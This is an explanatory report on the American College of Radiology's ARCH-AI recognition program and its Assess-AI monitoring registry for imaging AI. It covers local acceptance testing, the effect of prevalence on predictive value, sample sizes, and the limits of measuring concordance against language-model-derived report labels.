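# ARCH-AI: the American College of Radiology's recognition program for imaging AI governance

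## What ARCH-AI is and why cleared AI is tested again locally

ARCH-AI (ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI) recognizes radiology practices, hospital departments and health systems for how they manage artificial intelligence used on medical images. It does not recognize AI products. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional society of radiologists in the United States, launched the program in June 2024, and the college's Data Science Institute runs it. To earn recognition, a practice signs a statement, called an attestation, that it has the processes the ACR asks for. These include a governance group that decides which AI tools to use, a way to test the tools on local patients, and a way to notice when they stop working well. The practice then receives a badge to display in its waiting rooms and lobbies. The ACR (2024) wrote at the launch that the badge lets a practice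 show patients, payers and referring physicians that it is committed to using AI responsibly.

Much of the program follows from the premise that a regulator's permission to sell an AI tool does not establish how well the tool will work on a particular hospital's patients.

### What imaging AI does and what the FDA clears

A patient who arrives at an emergency department after a fall may have a CT scan, which produces a stack of cross-sectional images of the head. The scan joins a queue for a radiologist to read, and a copy goes to an AI tool that searches for patterns resembling bleeding inside the skull. If the tool finds one, it flags the scan so the radiologist can read it ahead of the others. Commercial tools take between 2 and 12 minutes, according to *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and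 colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 45 studies. Manufacturers build these tools by training a neural network on CT scans that radiologists have already labeled, so their performance depends heavily on which scans were included.

The bleeding detector in this example is a triage tool. It changes the order in which radiologists read scans and leaves the diagnosis to them. A detection tool marks a finding on the image, such as a lung nodule, for the radiologist to accept or dismiss. A measurement tool calculates values such as a tumor's volume and its change since the last scan. The consequences of an error depend on the type of tool. If a triage tool misses a bleed, the patient waits in the ordinary queue. A measurement error can make a stable tumor appear to grow.

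The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, treats standalone imaging AI as a medical device. FDA clearance lets the manufacturer market the device for a stated intended use. The manufacturer describes that use in the instructions for use (IFU), along with directions and test results. To get clearance, the manufacturer must demonstrate that the device is safe and effective. As the ACR explained in its *Bulletin*, manufacturers typically do so by testing the device on a portion of their own data that they held back from training. This guards against a tool that has merely memorized its training scans, but it is weaker evidence of how the tool will perform at a hospital whose scans differ from the manufacturer's.

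*ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) lists four things that can make local results differ from premarket ones: patients, scanners, protocols and workflows. Compared with the premarket tests, a hospital may use a different make of scanner or reconstruct its images in thicker slices, and its patients may be older or fewer of them may have the condition. Its routing rules may include examinations that the manufacturer never meant the tool to process. These conditions also change after purchase, when a practice replaces a scanner or takes over another imaging site. The tool's performance can then decline, which radiologists call drift.

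The number of products is growing. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the FDA's update of September 4, 2026, about 76% of them in radiology. RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* puts the total at 1,524 through the first quarter of the year, with 1,164 in radiology. Triage tools dominated the early market, but the mix has shifted. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that image-processing software was the largest group among the 211 devices the FDA added to its list in July 2025, with 58 clearances.

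### How cleared tools perform in hospitals

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three bleeding detectors on the same patients at a large emergency hospital in Stockholm. All three had FDA clearance and the CE mark, which permits sale in Europe, and were in clinical use elsewhere. The team collected consecutive head CTs from August to December 2022 and had the manufacturers process them at default settings. After exclusions, 3,902 examinations remained.

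Two radiologists had already read every scan in routine care. If either of them or any of the tools had reported a possible bleed, a radiologist on the study team reviewed the images again, and a neuroradiologist settled the doubtful cases. This review confirmed bleeding in 176 patients, so the prevalence, or share of examined patients with the condition, was 4.5%.

Sensitivity is the share of actual bleeds that a tool flags. It was 61.4% for the first tool, 63.6% for the second and 90.3% for the third, made by the Israeli company Aidoc. (The other two manufacturers asked for anonymity.) The tools missed bleeds in 68, 64 and 17 patients, respectively, while the first human reader, usually a resident, missed 24. The tools also differed in positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct. About half of the first tool's alarms were false, compared with one in five of Aidoc's.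 A normal fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, and the vein channel beside it, caused many of the first tool's false alarms. Radiologists who know about this pattern can allow for it, but they are unlikely to learn of it from a summary accuracy figure.

Järlevi and colleagues used scans from only one manufacturer's scanners. They did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three tools had judged negative, so they may have missed some bleeds. They also give no premarket figures for the tools, so their results show how much cleared products vary but not how far each fell from its earlier performance.

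A second study tested the same product at another hospital. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran Aidoc's software on 2,153 emergency head CTs in Geneva without showing the radiologists its results. The table compares the two studies. Specificity, in the fourth column, is the share of bleed-free scans that the tool leaves unflagged.

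| Tool and study | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool, Järlevi and colleagues | 4.5% | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| Second tool, Järlevi and colleagues | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Aidoc, Järlevi and colleagues | 4.5% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| Aidoc, Pedrini and colleagues | 15.4% | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% |

Pedrini and colleagues also compiled five earlier studies of the same software, in which sensitivity ranged from 68.2% to 92.3%. Some of that spread comes from the studies' different methods of establishing who was bleeding. In Geneva, the attending radiologist's report served as the truth, without the second review that the Stockholm team carried out. Some of the spread plausibly reflects differences between the hospitals. In Geneva, the tool caught 97.7% of cases with several types of bleeding at once but only 58.5% of those with just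 a subdural hematoma, a collection of blood under the brain's outer membrane. It would therefore miss a larger share of bleeds at a hospital that sees many thin subdural ones.

Prevalence affects a tool's PPV, the share of its flags that are correct, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If the Geneva figures held for 1,000 scans, 154 patients would have a bleed. The tool would flag about 129 of them and raise about 47 false alarms, so 73% of its flags would be correct. At Stockholm's prevalence, only 45 patients in 1,000 would have a bleed. The same tool would flag 38 of them and raise 53 false alarms, and its PPV would drop to 41%. Coombs and colleagues describe this situation as common, since prevalence is often higher in the data behind a clearance than in the practice that buys the tool. The ACR noted in July 2026 that AI Central, its online catalog of cleared products,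 now has a calculator that predicts a tool's errors from a practice's own prevalence.

The ACR says that a flag from a triage tool raises the probability of disease, but that radiologists should treat an unflagged scan as carrying standard risk, not reduced risk. In Geneva, unflagged patients did have a lower risk, since only 3% of them had a bleed, compared with 15.4% of all patients. The rule is still sensible for reading scans, because the tool did not flag 53 of the 331 patients with a bleed.

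In a meta-analysis, Alhasan and colleagues found that sensitivity was 7.0 to 8.1% lower in clinical implementation than on benchmarks, for both commercial and research algorithms. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* similarly found that tools did worse in prospective studies, which follow patients as they arrive, than in retrospective ones.

An average decline of that size might be tolerable, but the spread between products is a more serious problem. A Stockholm hospital that relied on clearance and picked one of the three tools at random would have had a two-in-three chance of getting one that missed more than a third of bleeds. Järlevi and colleagues therefore recommend validation at each site before clinical use. ARCH-AI likewise calls for local acceptance testing, in which a practice checks a tool on its own data before relying on it in routine care. This testing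 takes some work; the Stockholm team needed five months of scans from a busy hospital to collect its 176 bleeds.

### Launch and spread

The ACR announced ARCH-AI on June 26, 2024, at a data science summit with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Christoph Wald, the radiologist who chaired the college's informatics commission, gave the reason in the announcement: even an FDA-cleared product "must be tested locally to ensure it works safely and as intended." In an interview for TechTarget's *Exploring ACR's AI quality assurance program for radiology*, he added that performance depends heavily on how closely a site's images resemble the training data, and that users also have to make sure performance does not degrade as their equipment and protocols change.

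The FDA has set out a framework for AI devices that includes monitoring after sale. But Keith Dreyer, a senior officer of the Data Science Institute, told the ACR's 2025 annual meeting that the agency had not developed such monitoring for these algorithms. He said it was therefore up to radiologists to find out how accurate the tools are in practice. Utano and Hudnall reported his remarks for ACR Press.

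The ACR developed the program with practices that already had experience with AI, but intended it mainly for those that had none. Wald told TechTarget that many sites had built custom connections between AI tools and older radiology systems, and that smaller practices without their own IT teams could not necessarily do the same. Early uptake does not seem to match that aim. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined, an average of about 44 facilities each, and that more than 50 further systems were in the pipeline. LMU Klinikum's *LMU Radiology receives first EU-wide certification* (2026) lists the Mayo Clinic, Mass General Brigham and Yale New Haven Health as recognized centers in the United States, none of which is new to AI. The 965 facilities may well include small practices,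 but the count by health system does not show how many.

Inselspital, the university hospital of Bern, Switzerland, was the first site outside the United States, AuntMinnieEurope (2026) reported on January 30. The ACR presented the hospital's participation as a sign of growing international agreement on how to oversee imaging AI. In June, LMU University Hospital in Munich became the first site in the European Union. By LMU Klinikum's count, Europe then had three recognized centers, two of them Swiss.

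### How a practice gets recognized

A practice earns recognition in three steps. It first compares what it does now with the ACR's criteria, which cover governance, selection of tools, acceptance testing and monitoring, including participation in Assess-AI, the college's registry of AI results from clinical use. It then closes the gaps, with the ACR's help if it wants. Finally, it attests that it meets the criteria. Coombs and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACR, call the criteria "intentionally not prescriptive". Each practice decides how its governance group works and what counts as an adequate test.

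ACR's *Site Attestation Information*, the document that lists the criteria, gives no fee or renewal period and does not describe any check by the ACR on whether an attestation is true. At the launch the college called the program "low-cost", and Wald later said that members and nonmembers could get the registry at very low cost, but neither gave a price. Applicants will have to ask the ACR for one, and will also need staff time. According to Coombs and colleagues, staff time for the registry is concentrated at the start and around events such as scanner upgrades or new versions of a tool.

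The number of recognized sites is also uncertain. The figure of 22 health systems appears to predate the program's expansion abroad, since the article that gives it describes foreign health systems as still approaching the ACR about similar programs. Neither the college's announcement of the Bern site nor its July 2026 overview of its AI programs gives a newer total.

The ACR may eventually retire ARCH-AI. In March 2025, its leaders wrote that they expected to do so once they had a formal accreditation program, in which outside reviewers evaluate a facility, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. The ACR launched that program on December 1, 2026, and ten pilot sites are to begin in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

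## Meeting the criteria before an AI tool goes into use

Most of the criteria in the ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* are one or two sentences long, and the document does not list any records a practice must submit. Each practice therefore decides what paperwork would support its signature, and anyone evaluating the practice must decide what to request.

The ACR gives fuller advice in a practice parameter, a policy document describing good practice, which it wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The ACR's Council approved it in May 2026, and ACR practice parameters take effect on October 1 of the year they are approved. SIIM (2026) called the new document the industry's first comprehensive "operating manual" for using AI in clinical work, and the ACR (2026) said it covers many of the same topics as ARCH-AI. The ACR has published a preview of the provisions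 online, but the wording now in force may differ in places.

The ARCH-AI criteria do not mention the practice parameter. The parameter's preamble describes it as an educational tool, not a set of inflexible rules or a legal standard of care. Courts may still consider it, and the preamble itself cites a 2003 Arizona case in which a concurring opinion called such guidelines useful for determining what duty a doctor owed.

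### Governance

A practice needs an AI governance group that develops policies for evaluating, accepting, monitoring and withdrawing AI tools. The group must have at least a clinical champion and a technical lead. The ACR says it would typically also include administrators, data scientists and radiologists with expertise in the relevant area. The criteria don't specify how often the group meets or whether it can overrule a department head who wants a particular product. Minutes are better evidence that the group does its job than a membership list, especially if they record a tool that the group rejected or sent back for more testing.

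Under the practice parameter, members of the group should also be impartial about the tool under review, to avoid conflicts of interest. The group's makeup may therefore change from one decision to the next, and a manufacturer would not join a discussion of its own product. The group should meet regularly and keep notes.

The ACR preview conflicts with ARCH-AI on one point, the role of the clinical champion. The ARCH-AI criteria put a clinical champion in the governance group, but in the preview the clinical champion is the person who requests a new tool and should stay out of the group. A practice can serve the purpose of both rules by keeping a permanent clinical lead in the group and having members sit out decisions on tools they request. The practice should check this point against the published text.

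ARCH-AI also requires an inventory of the AI tools in clinical use, which should include "Model Version, Deployment Date, and/or Instructions For Use". Because of the "and/or", a list with just one of these items would seem to qualify. Such a list would be little help if radiologists started to see odd results after a manufacturer's update, since the practice would need both the version and the date to link the results to the update. Coombs and colleagues recommend also recording what triggers each tool, its inputs and outputs, the license terms and the person responsible for it. The practice parameter adds acceptance test results, training logs, monitoring data and contact details for the manufacturer's support staff.

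The last governance criterion requires a check by the local cybersecurity or compliance team before a tool goes live. The ACR does not say what the team should examine. An approval dated before the tool's first day in use would show that the check took place. An earlier check is often wiser, because a practice may send patients' scans to a manufacturer during testing. The practice parameter advises removing identifying details from test data whenever feasible. If identifiable data remain, the practice and the manufacturer should sign a business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy law requires for such sharing.

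### Choosing a tool

ARCH-AI practices must consult AI Central, the ACR's catalog of AI products, or do similar research. The catalog is free, and users can search it by anatomy, disease or vendor. ACR staff take product information from the documents that manufacturers file with the FDA for clearance. Through its Transparent-AI program, the ACR also asks manufacturers for details that help buyers judge whether a product suits their patients. Manufacturers provide these voluntarily, so a buyer may have to ask the vendor who was in the training and test data.

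The AI Central catalog did not include AI built into scanners and other imaging equipment when the ACR explained the program in its *Bulletin*. It concentrates on software that analyzes images, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, so a practice that wants a report-drafting tool will have to look elsewhere.

Vendors and brokers sometimes offer free trials. The ACR (2026) reported that when a member asked about these at its 2026 annual meeting, the panel stressed the need for a neutral evaluation strategy. A seller that runs a trial may choose the cases and the measure of success. A practice can avoid this by choosing both itself before the trial begins. A short written comparison of the products the practice considered, with the reasons for its choice, would be reasonable evidence that it met the selection criterion.

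The practice must also document which examinations go to each tool. Medical images use a standard format called DICOM, which labels each file with details such as the type of scanner and the body part. Routing rules use these labels to select scans. A rule that selects every CT labeled "head" may also send the tool scans of children, or scans with injected contrast dye, that the manufacturer never intended it to read. Because the written rule alone isn't enough evidence, a reviewer could also ask for a list of the examinations processed in a week and check whether the rule picked the right ones.

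Finally, the practice must state the purpose of each tool and periodically re-evaluate whether the tool is achieving it. The ACR sets no interval. Wald said in Health Imaging's *ACR Assess-AI national data registry tracks performance of clinical algorithms* that responsible use starts with defining and documenting the problem to solve. "Improve emergency care" is too vague to check, but the group can measure whether a tool cuts the time from scan to report for patients with a brain bleed. Even an accurate tool can fail to cut that time. If radiologists already open emergency head scans within five minutes, a bleeding detector that takes ten will rarely change the order in which they read them.

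### Testing a tool on local scans

For acceptance testing, a practice needs a documented process for local experts to assess the tool's performance on local data. The ACR defines an expert broadly, as someone with specialized knowledge of the relevant domain, dataset or problem. It sets no sample size, required metric or pass mark, so a practice could truthfully sign the attestation if its written process were only to run 20 scans and ask a radiologist for an opinion.

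This process has to come before "long term clinical deployment in routine care", so it can include a short trial on live patients. The practice parameter allows testing either in a "sandbox" cut off from the systems used for patient care, or after release to a small number of users. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends offline tests on the institution's own data, then a limited trial, then full deployment. Starting offline makes sense because it puts no patient at risk, but only a live trial can show whether radiologists notice the flags and act on them.

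In an offline test, the practice runs the tool on past scans and compares the results with the radiologists' reports. When the two disagree, a radiologist looks at the images again and decides which was right. Coombs and colleagues advise practices to set minimum performance thresholds, choose a representative sample and finish testing before the tool goes into production. The practice parameter also calls for practices to agree on metrics before the evaluation and tailor them to the relevant patients and examination types. In comments to the FDA, the ACR listed several possible metrics, including the rate of missed critical findings, sensitivity, positive predictive value and error rates in demographic subgroups.

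Good evidence of acceptance testing would be a protocol dated before the test, a description of how the practice chose the scans, the results, and the governance group's decision.

### How prevalence changes the result

The Geneva figures showed that a tool's PPV falls as prevalence does, and the drop can be steeper than it was there. The table shows the results for a hypothetical tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, run on 2,000 scans, if 40% of the patients have the condition and if only 5% do.

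| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 800 | 760 | 120 | 40 | 86% |
| 5% | 100 | 95 | 190 | 5 | 33% |

At 5% prevalence, radiologists meet two false alarms for every correct flag, and some will start to ignore the flags.

A practice can overlook this drop when it builds a test set by hand. Because positive cases are scarce, it may search the archive for reports that mention a bleed and then add some normal scans. If 40% of the resulting set is positive, the test may still give a fair estimate of sensitivity and specificity, but the PPV of 86% will be far too optimistic for routine work. The practice can calculate the expected PPV from the measured sensitivity and specificity and its own prevalence. Archive searches also find only the bleeds that radiologists reported, so the test cannot show whether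 the tool catches the ones they missed, and no calculation can correct for this.

### How many scans a test needs

If a test includes 50 positive cases and the tool finds 45 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 79% to 96%. The result is compatible with a tool that misses anywhere from one case in five to one in 25.

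The next table gives the interval for the same measured sensitivity at three sample sizes. The last column shows roughly how many consecutive scans a practice would need to collect that many positive cases at 5% prevalence.

| Positive cases | Found by the tool | 95% interval for sensitivity | Consecutive scans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 400 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 1,000 |
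| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 4,000 |

Specificity is much easier to estimate precisely than sensitivity, because most patients do not have the condition. At 5% prevalence, 1,000 scans include 950 negative scans. If the tool correctly leaves 855 of those unflagged, its specificity is 90%, with a confidence interval of about 88% to 92%. The number of positive cases usually limits what a practice can learn, and readers cannot see that limit in a report that gives only the total number of scans.

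A pass mark should allow for the uncertainty. A group that wants to be confident that sensitivity is above 80% should require the lower end of the interval to be above 80%, and 45 out of 50 would then narrowly fail. The group could still accept the tool, for instance because radiologists will read every scan anyway, but it should record its reason.

### How a test can mislead

A group that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that the tool already meets. If a tool finds 42 of 50 cases (84%) and the practice has already signed the contract, the group may decide that 80% is adequate. It can also switch to a more favorable metric, such as negative predictive value, the share of unflagged scans that are truly free of the condition. At 5% prevalence, software that never flagged anything would have a negative predictive value of 95%.

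The choice of scans can distort a test just as badly. A practice with several sites may test a tool only on scans from its main hospital, which has the newest scanner, and then use the tool at every site. The mix of cases can also distort the results. In Geneva, Aidoc's software did worst on patients with only a subdural bleed, so a test set with few such patients would have made it look better than it was.

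The practice parameter advises tailoring metrics to subgroups, which addresses this problem in principle, but few practices have enough cases to do so rigorously. If 10 of 50 bleeds were subdural and the tool found 6 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity to subdural bleeds would run from about 31% to 83%. That range is too wide to establish whether the tool is good enough for subdural bleeds, but the result is a reason to review the four missed scans and collect more cases.

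A practice may be able to adjust a tool that does poorly instead of rejecting it. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends changing the threshold at which the tool flags a scan if local results warrant it, and recalibrating the tool where the product supports this and the law permits it. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The practice should then test the new setting on fresh scans, because a threshold tends to perform better on the scans used to tune it than on new ones.

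### Training the users

The acceptance testing criteria also require the practice to document how it trains the tool's users and to give them the manufacturer's instructions for use (IFU). The ACR recommends supplemental training but leaves its content and length to the practice.

Emailing the IFU would satisfy the distribution requirement but would not show that anyone had read it. The practice parameter calls for training logs and for an IFU that users can easily access from the day the tool goes live. It also encourages further training after some time in use, so that radiologists can share problems they have noticed with each other and the governance group.

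Much of the best training material comes from the acceptance test. Radiologists can learn from its false alarms which normal structures the tool tends to flag by mistake. Coombs and colleagues suggest telling users the expected trade-off between sensitivity and PPV at the practice's own prevalence. A radiologist who expects two flags in three to be wrong is less likely to accept a flag without checking it, or to give up on the tool after a run of false alarms.

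### Use beyond the intended purpose

Off-label use means using a tool outside the intended use for which the FDA cleared it. The ARCH-AI criteria have no specific rule about it. The ACR preview gives the example of triage software, which a practice should not use for diagnosis unless it has made an informed decision to do so. According to the preview, practices and their physicians are ultimately responsible and liable for the care they give.

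Off-label use can begin without anyone deciding to allow it. Emergency physicians who can see a bleeding detector's results may come to treat an unflagged scan as an all-clear and send patients home before a radiologist has read it. They are then using the tool to rule out bleeding, and a miss has much worse consequences than leaving a scan in the ordinary reading queue. A loose routing rule can also cause off-label use by sending children's scans to a tool cleared only for adults.

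Coombs and colleagues say that people outside the radiology department often press to expand a tool's use. They advise checking the intended use in the inventory, then either blocking the expansion or treating it as a new use with its own acceptance testing and monitoring. The new test has to match the new use. If a tool will be used to rule out bleeds, the most important figure is the number of patients whose bleeds it misses, which an earlier test of how well it prioritized the queue may not have examined closely. The practice should be able to show who approved the expansion, on what evidence, and how it told users.

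### Models a practice builds itself

A hospital that develops its own AI models without FDA clearance must attest to that separately. Practices that use only cleared products can skip this part. The ACR gives no criteria specific to locally developed models, even though they have not had the premarket testing that cleared products have. The general requirements for an inventory, local testing and monitoring presumably still apply.

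The separate attestation also does not address purchased software that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device, which can include generative AI for text. The practice parameter recommends additional oversight for both locally developed models and generative AI. This oversight may include more resources for monitoring, further legal or compliance review, and review by an institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on human subjects.

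Testing on local data and managing conflicts of interest both need extra care when a hospital builds its own model. The developers often trained the model on the hospital's own scans, so a local test is fair only if it uses scans held back from training. The developer may also be a senior radiologist who sits on the governance group. By the practice parameter's logic, that person should present the model and leave the decision to others. The hospital could cover both points by recording which scans it used for training and which for testing, and by keeping minutes that show who made the decision.

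### Practices without data scientists

Under the practice parameter, data scientists may help design sound local tests, including the number and type of examinations. Neither the parameter nor ARCH-AI requires a data scientist, and many small practices have none.

A practice can handle the statistics without a specialist, since free calculators can produce the intervals given above. Time is the bigger obstacle. A practice that performs ten head CTs a day needs 100 days to accumulate 1,000. Using archived scans removes the wait, but someone still has to compare each result with a report. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the prevalence is 5%, the tool will disagree with the report on about 100 of the 1,000 scans, and a radiologist will have to recheck each of them.

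The ACR designed Assess-AI, its monitoring registry, to help with acceptance testing too, by automating the comparison with radiologists' reports. Another ACR platform, AI-LAB, lets institutions evaluate models on their own data, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, though the ACR describes it mainly as an educational environment. A small practice can also ask a larger hospital for its test results, which are more informative the more similar the two sites' scanners and patients are.

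Some practices will still not find 50 positive cases in a reasonable time. A smaller test is worth running because it can reveal major failures, such as a routing rule that sends the wrong scans or a tool that cannot process the practice's images. It is much less useful for measuring accuracy. Even if the tool finds 10 out of 10 positive cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 72%. These practices would do better to start with a few users and keep collecting cases than to report a sensitivity of 100%.

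## Monitoring AI in use with the Assess-AI registry

ARCH-AI requires a practice to have "a mechanism to monitor model(s)" and to register for Assess-AI. The ACR sets no metric, threshold or frequency for the mechanism. A practice could arguably meet that requirement by having a radiologist check 50 AI results against the reports once a year.

Even so, the criterion goes beyond US regulation. Radiology practices are not required to monitor AI performance continuously, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*. In an interview study, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, many because their projects were at an early stage. A fairly common method among the participants was to compare past AI results with radiologists' reports by hand, a comparison that Assess-AI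 automates.

### Whether recognition requires data

The ACR has worded the registry criterion in several ways. When it launched ARCH-AI in June 2024, it listed "contributing" to the registry. A later ACR web page uses "participating", and Coombs and colleagues used "contributing" again in April 2026. The attestation document only requires practices to "register to participate", so under that wording a practice can earn recognition without sending the registry any examinations.

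Early participation fits this reading. When Radiology Business reported that 22 health systems had joined ARCH-AI, only four systems were fully live in Assess-AI, and dozens more were still arranging contracts or setting up. So at least 18 of the 22 had joined without being fully live in the registry, though some may have been sending test data.

Anyone judging a recognized practice should ask whether it sends data to Assess-AI, and for which tools. The practice can answer with its accrual report, which shows the examinations the registry has received and whether each is complete.

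### One examination's path through the registry

The ACR launched Assess-AI on November 18, 2024. Bizzo's presentation to an FDA advisory committee, *Assess-AI* (2024), described a pilot with 15 sites and two uses of AI, one for bleeding inside the skull and one for blood clots in the lungs.

Suppose an AI tool flags a head scan at a hospital in the registry, and a radiologist reads the scan and writes a report. ACR Connect, a free program that runs on the hospital's own server or private cloud, then collects the AI result, the report text, the patient's demographic details and technical data about the scan. It can take these from the image archive, the medical record and the AI platform, according to the ACR's *What Data is Used*. A hospital without those connections can upload spreadsheet files instead.

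Before the data leave the hospital, ACR Connect replaces the numbers that identify the patient, the examination and the physician with codes. According to the ACR, only the hospital can trace the codes back to the original numbers. The examination date is the only protected health information that the registry requires. Free text is harder to de-identify than a number because a radiologist may have dictated a name into the report. The hospital remains responsible for de-identification, and its staff can preview the data before sending them.

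At the registry, a large language model answers a question about the report. The ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* gives this example: "In the report above, does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage?" The model's answer, "positive" or "negative", becomes the surrogate label, which stands in for a verified diagnosis. In Bizzo's slides, the model also recorded whether the report expressed high or low certainty and whether the scan's quality was adequate. The ACR runs the models through an Amazon service and says that neither Amazon nor the models' developers can use the reports.

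The registry then compares the label with the AI result. The examination is concordant if both are positive or both are negative, and discordant if they differ. Every month, the facility gets an updated concordance rate for each tool and use, which it can compare with the national rate and the rates at similar facilities.

The comparison chart shows the national concordance rate with a 95% confidence interval and marks the facility's own rate with a star (Stjepanovic, 2025, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*). The interval reflects uncertainty about the national rate, not the normal range for individual hospitals. A facility that measures 90% concordance on 400 scans has its own interval of about 87% to 93%. Its star can easily fall outside the national interval by chance or because its patients differ.

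The hospital can review discordant cases in the Forensics app on ACR Connect. A reviewer traces the code back to the patient, opens the images, report and AI output together, and decides which result was right. The reviewer can also send feedback to the registry, although Coombs and colleagues do not say whether this changes the concordance rate.

### Supported uses and fees

In 2026 the ACR listed 12 uses that the registry supports:

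- **Head and neck:** bleeding inside the skull, blockage of a large brain artery, pressure that displaces brain tissue (mass effect), obstructive hydrocephalus (a buildup of fluid in the brain) and fractures of the neck vertebrae.
- **Chest and abdomen:** pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries), pneumothorax (air around the lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), free air in the abdomen and badly placed tubes.
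- **Measurements and categories:** bone age and breast density.

The ACR has prepared other use cases that will go live once a site needs them, according to its *The Long-Range Nature of Informatics*. Stjepanovic's guide mentions lung nodules on CT, which are missing from the 2026 list, so a practice with a nodule detector should ask whether the registry covers it. Registering does not provide performance monitoring for tools outside the list, so the practice needs its own way to monitor them.

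The registry has a published price, unlike ARCH-AI recognition. A practice with up to five radiologists and five imaging locations pays $1,500. One with 16 to 25 radiologists and 6 to 15 locations pays $2,500, and the maximum is $12,500, for more than 55 radiologists and more than 55 locations. The price depends far more on the number of locations than on the number of radiologists. Organizations new to the ACR's registries also pay a one-time fee of $500. The fee schedule does not state whether the main fee is annual. The ACR, which writes the criteria and charges for the registry, describes itself as an independent trusted third party.

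### What the concordance rate measures

Consider 1,000 head scans, of which 50 show a bleed. The radiologists' reports mention 46 of the bleeds and never mention one that isn't there. The AI tool flags 45 of the true bleeds, including 3 that the reports missed, and raises 95 false alarms. If the language model labels every report correctly, the registry receives these results:

| | Report mentions a bleed | Report mentions no bleed | Total |
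|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 42 | 98 | 140 |
| AI does not flag the scan | 4 | 856 | 860 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

The AI's results match the radiologists' reports on 42 positive scans and 856 negative ones, so concordance is 89.8%. The 98 flagged scans without a reported bleed include 3 with bleeds that the radiologists missed, so the tool's most valuable results count as errors. Another bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed counts as an agreement.

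When only about one scan in 20 shows a bleed, the overall agreement rate depends mostly on the negative scans. A tool that never flagged anything would be useless, but it would agree with all 954 negative reports and score 95.4%, more than five percentage points above the working tool.

For this reason, a practice should examine positives and negatives separately. The working tool flagged 42 of the 46 reported bleeds (91%) and left 856 of the other 954 scans unflagged (90%). The tool that never flags would score 0% and 100%. In this example, the 91% is close to the working tool's real sensitivity of 90%, and the PPV calculated from the reports, 30%, is close to the real PPV of 32%. Labels that are wrong for some patients can therefore still give a fairly good estimate of the tool's overall performance.

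The single rate can also barely change when the tool gets dangerously worse. Suppose the tool starts flagging only 28 of the 46 reported bleeds, or 61%. If nothing else changes, concordance falls only from 89.8% to 88.4%. On 1,000 scans a month, a change that small could easily be due to chance.

### When radiologists follow the AI

Comparing the AI result with the radiologist's report works best when the radiologist reaches a conclusion without the tool's help. In routine care, the radiologist has often seen the AI result before finishing the report, so the two may agree because the AI result influenced the report.

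Suppose the radiologists in the example come to trust the tool too much. They report a bleed on 20 of the 95 scans with false alarms, and they miss 2 of the 4 bleeds that they previously caught without a flag. Concordance rises from 89.8% to 92.0%, and the tool's sensitivity, measured against the reports, rises from 91% to 97%. Both figures rise even though the tool has not changed and 22 more patients have a wrong report.

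Concordance can also rise because reports become more accurate. If the flags prompt radiologists to look again and they find the 3 bleeds they had missed, it rises to 90.1%. You can't tell from the rate alone whether reports have improved or radiologists are trusting the AI too much.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* measured agreement between radiology readers and two chest X-ray tools at two hospital trusts in the British National Health Service. Over three months, agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers interpreted the rise as a possible sign of growing reliance on automation. But they ran the tools on past X-rays to simulate deployment, so the result is limited evidence of how radiologists respond to live flags.

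A practice can test for the problem by having a radiologist reread a sample of scans without seeing the AI results or the original reports. The sample should include scans on which the AI and the report agreed, because the Forensics review of disagreements misses errors that appear in both.

The ACR calls its labels "surrogate ground truth" because a language model infers them and no radiologist annotates the cases. It acknowledges that these models can hallucinate and be overconfident, and says it tests its prompts and models and monitors their performance. Local review can show that an apparent AI error was really a radiologist's miss. This reasonably addresses the problem of the 3 extra catches if someone reviews the cases, but it doesn't address radiologists who make a mistake because they followed the AI.

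### How accurate the labels are

The ACR's Data Science Institute described the registry's technical framework in a 2026 article in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. According to the ACR's announcement, the design combines local data collection, labels from a language model, central benchmarking and local review of discordant cases. The announcement does not include the labels' accuracy or the number of participating sites or examinations. A practice should get the accuracy figure for its own use case before relying on the dashboard, because labeling a bleed is a different task from labeling a misplaced tube.

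*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, shows how much the labels can matter. It examined 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals, all processed by a commercial bleeding detector from Viz.ai. Nine language models read each report's impression (its summary section) and recorded whether it described a bleed. Two radiologists then checked 1,726 of the reports, including all those where the models' consensus disagreed with the detector.

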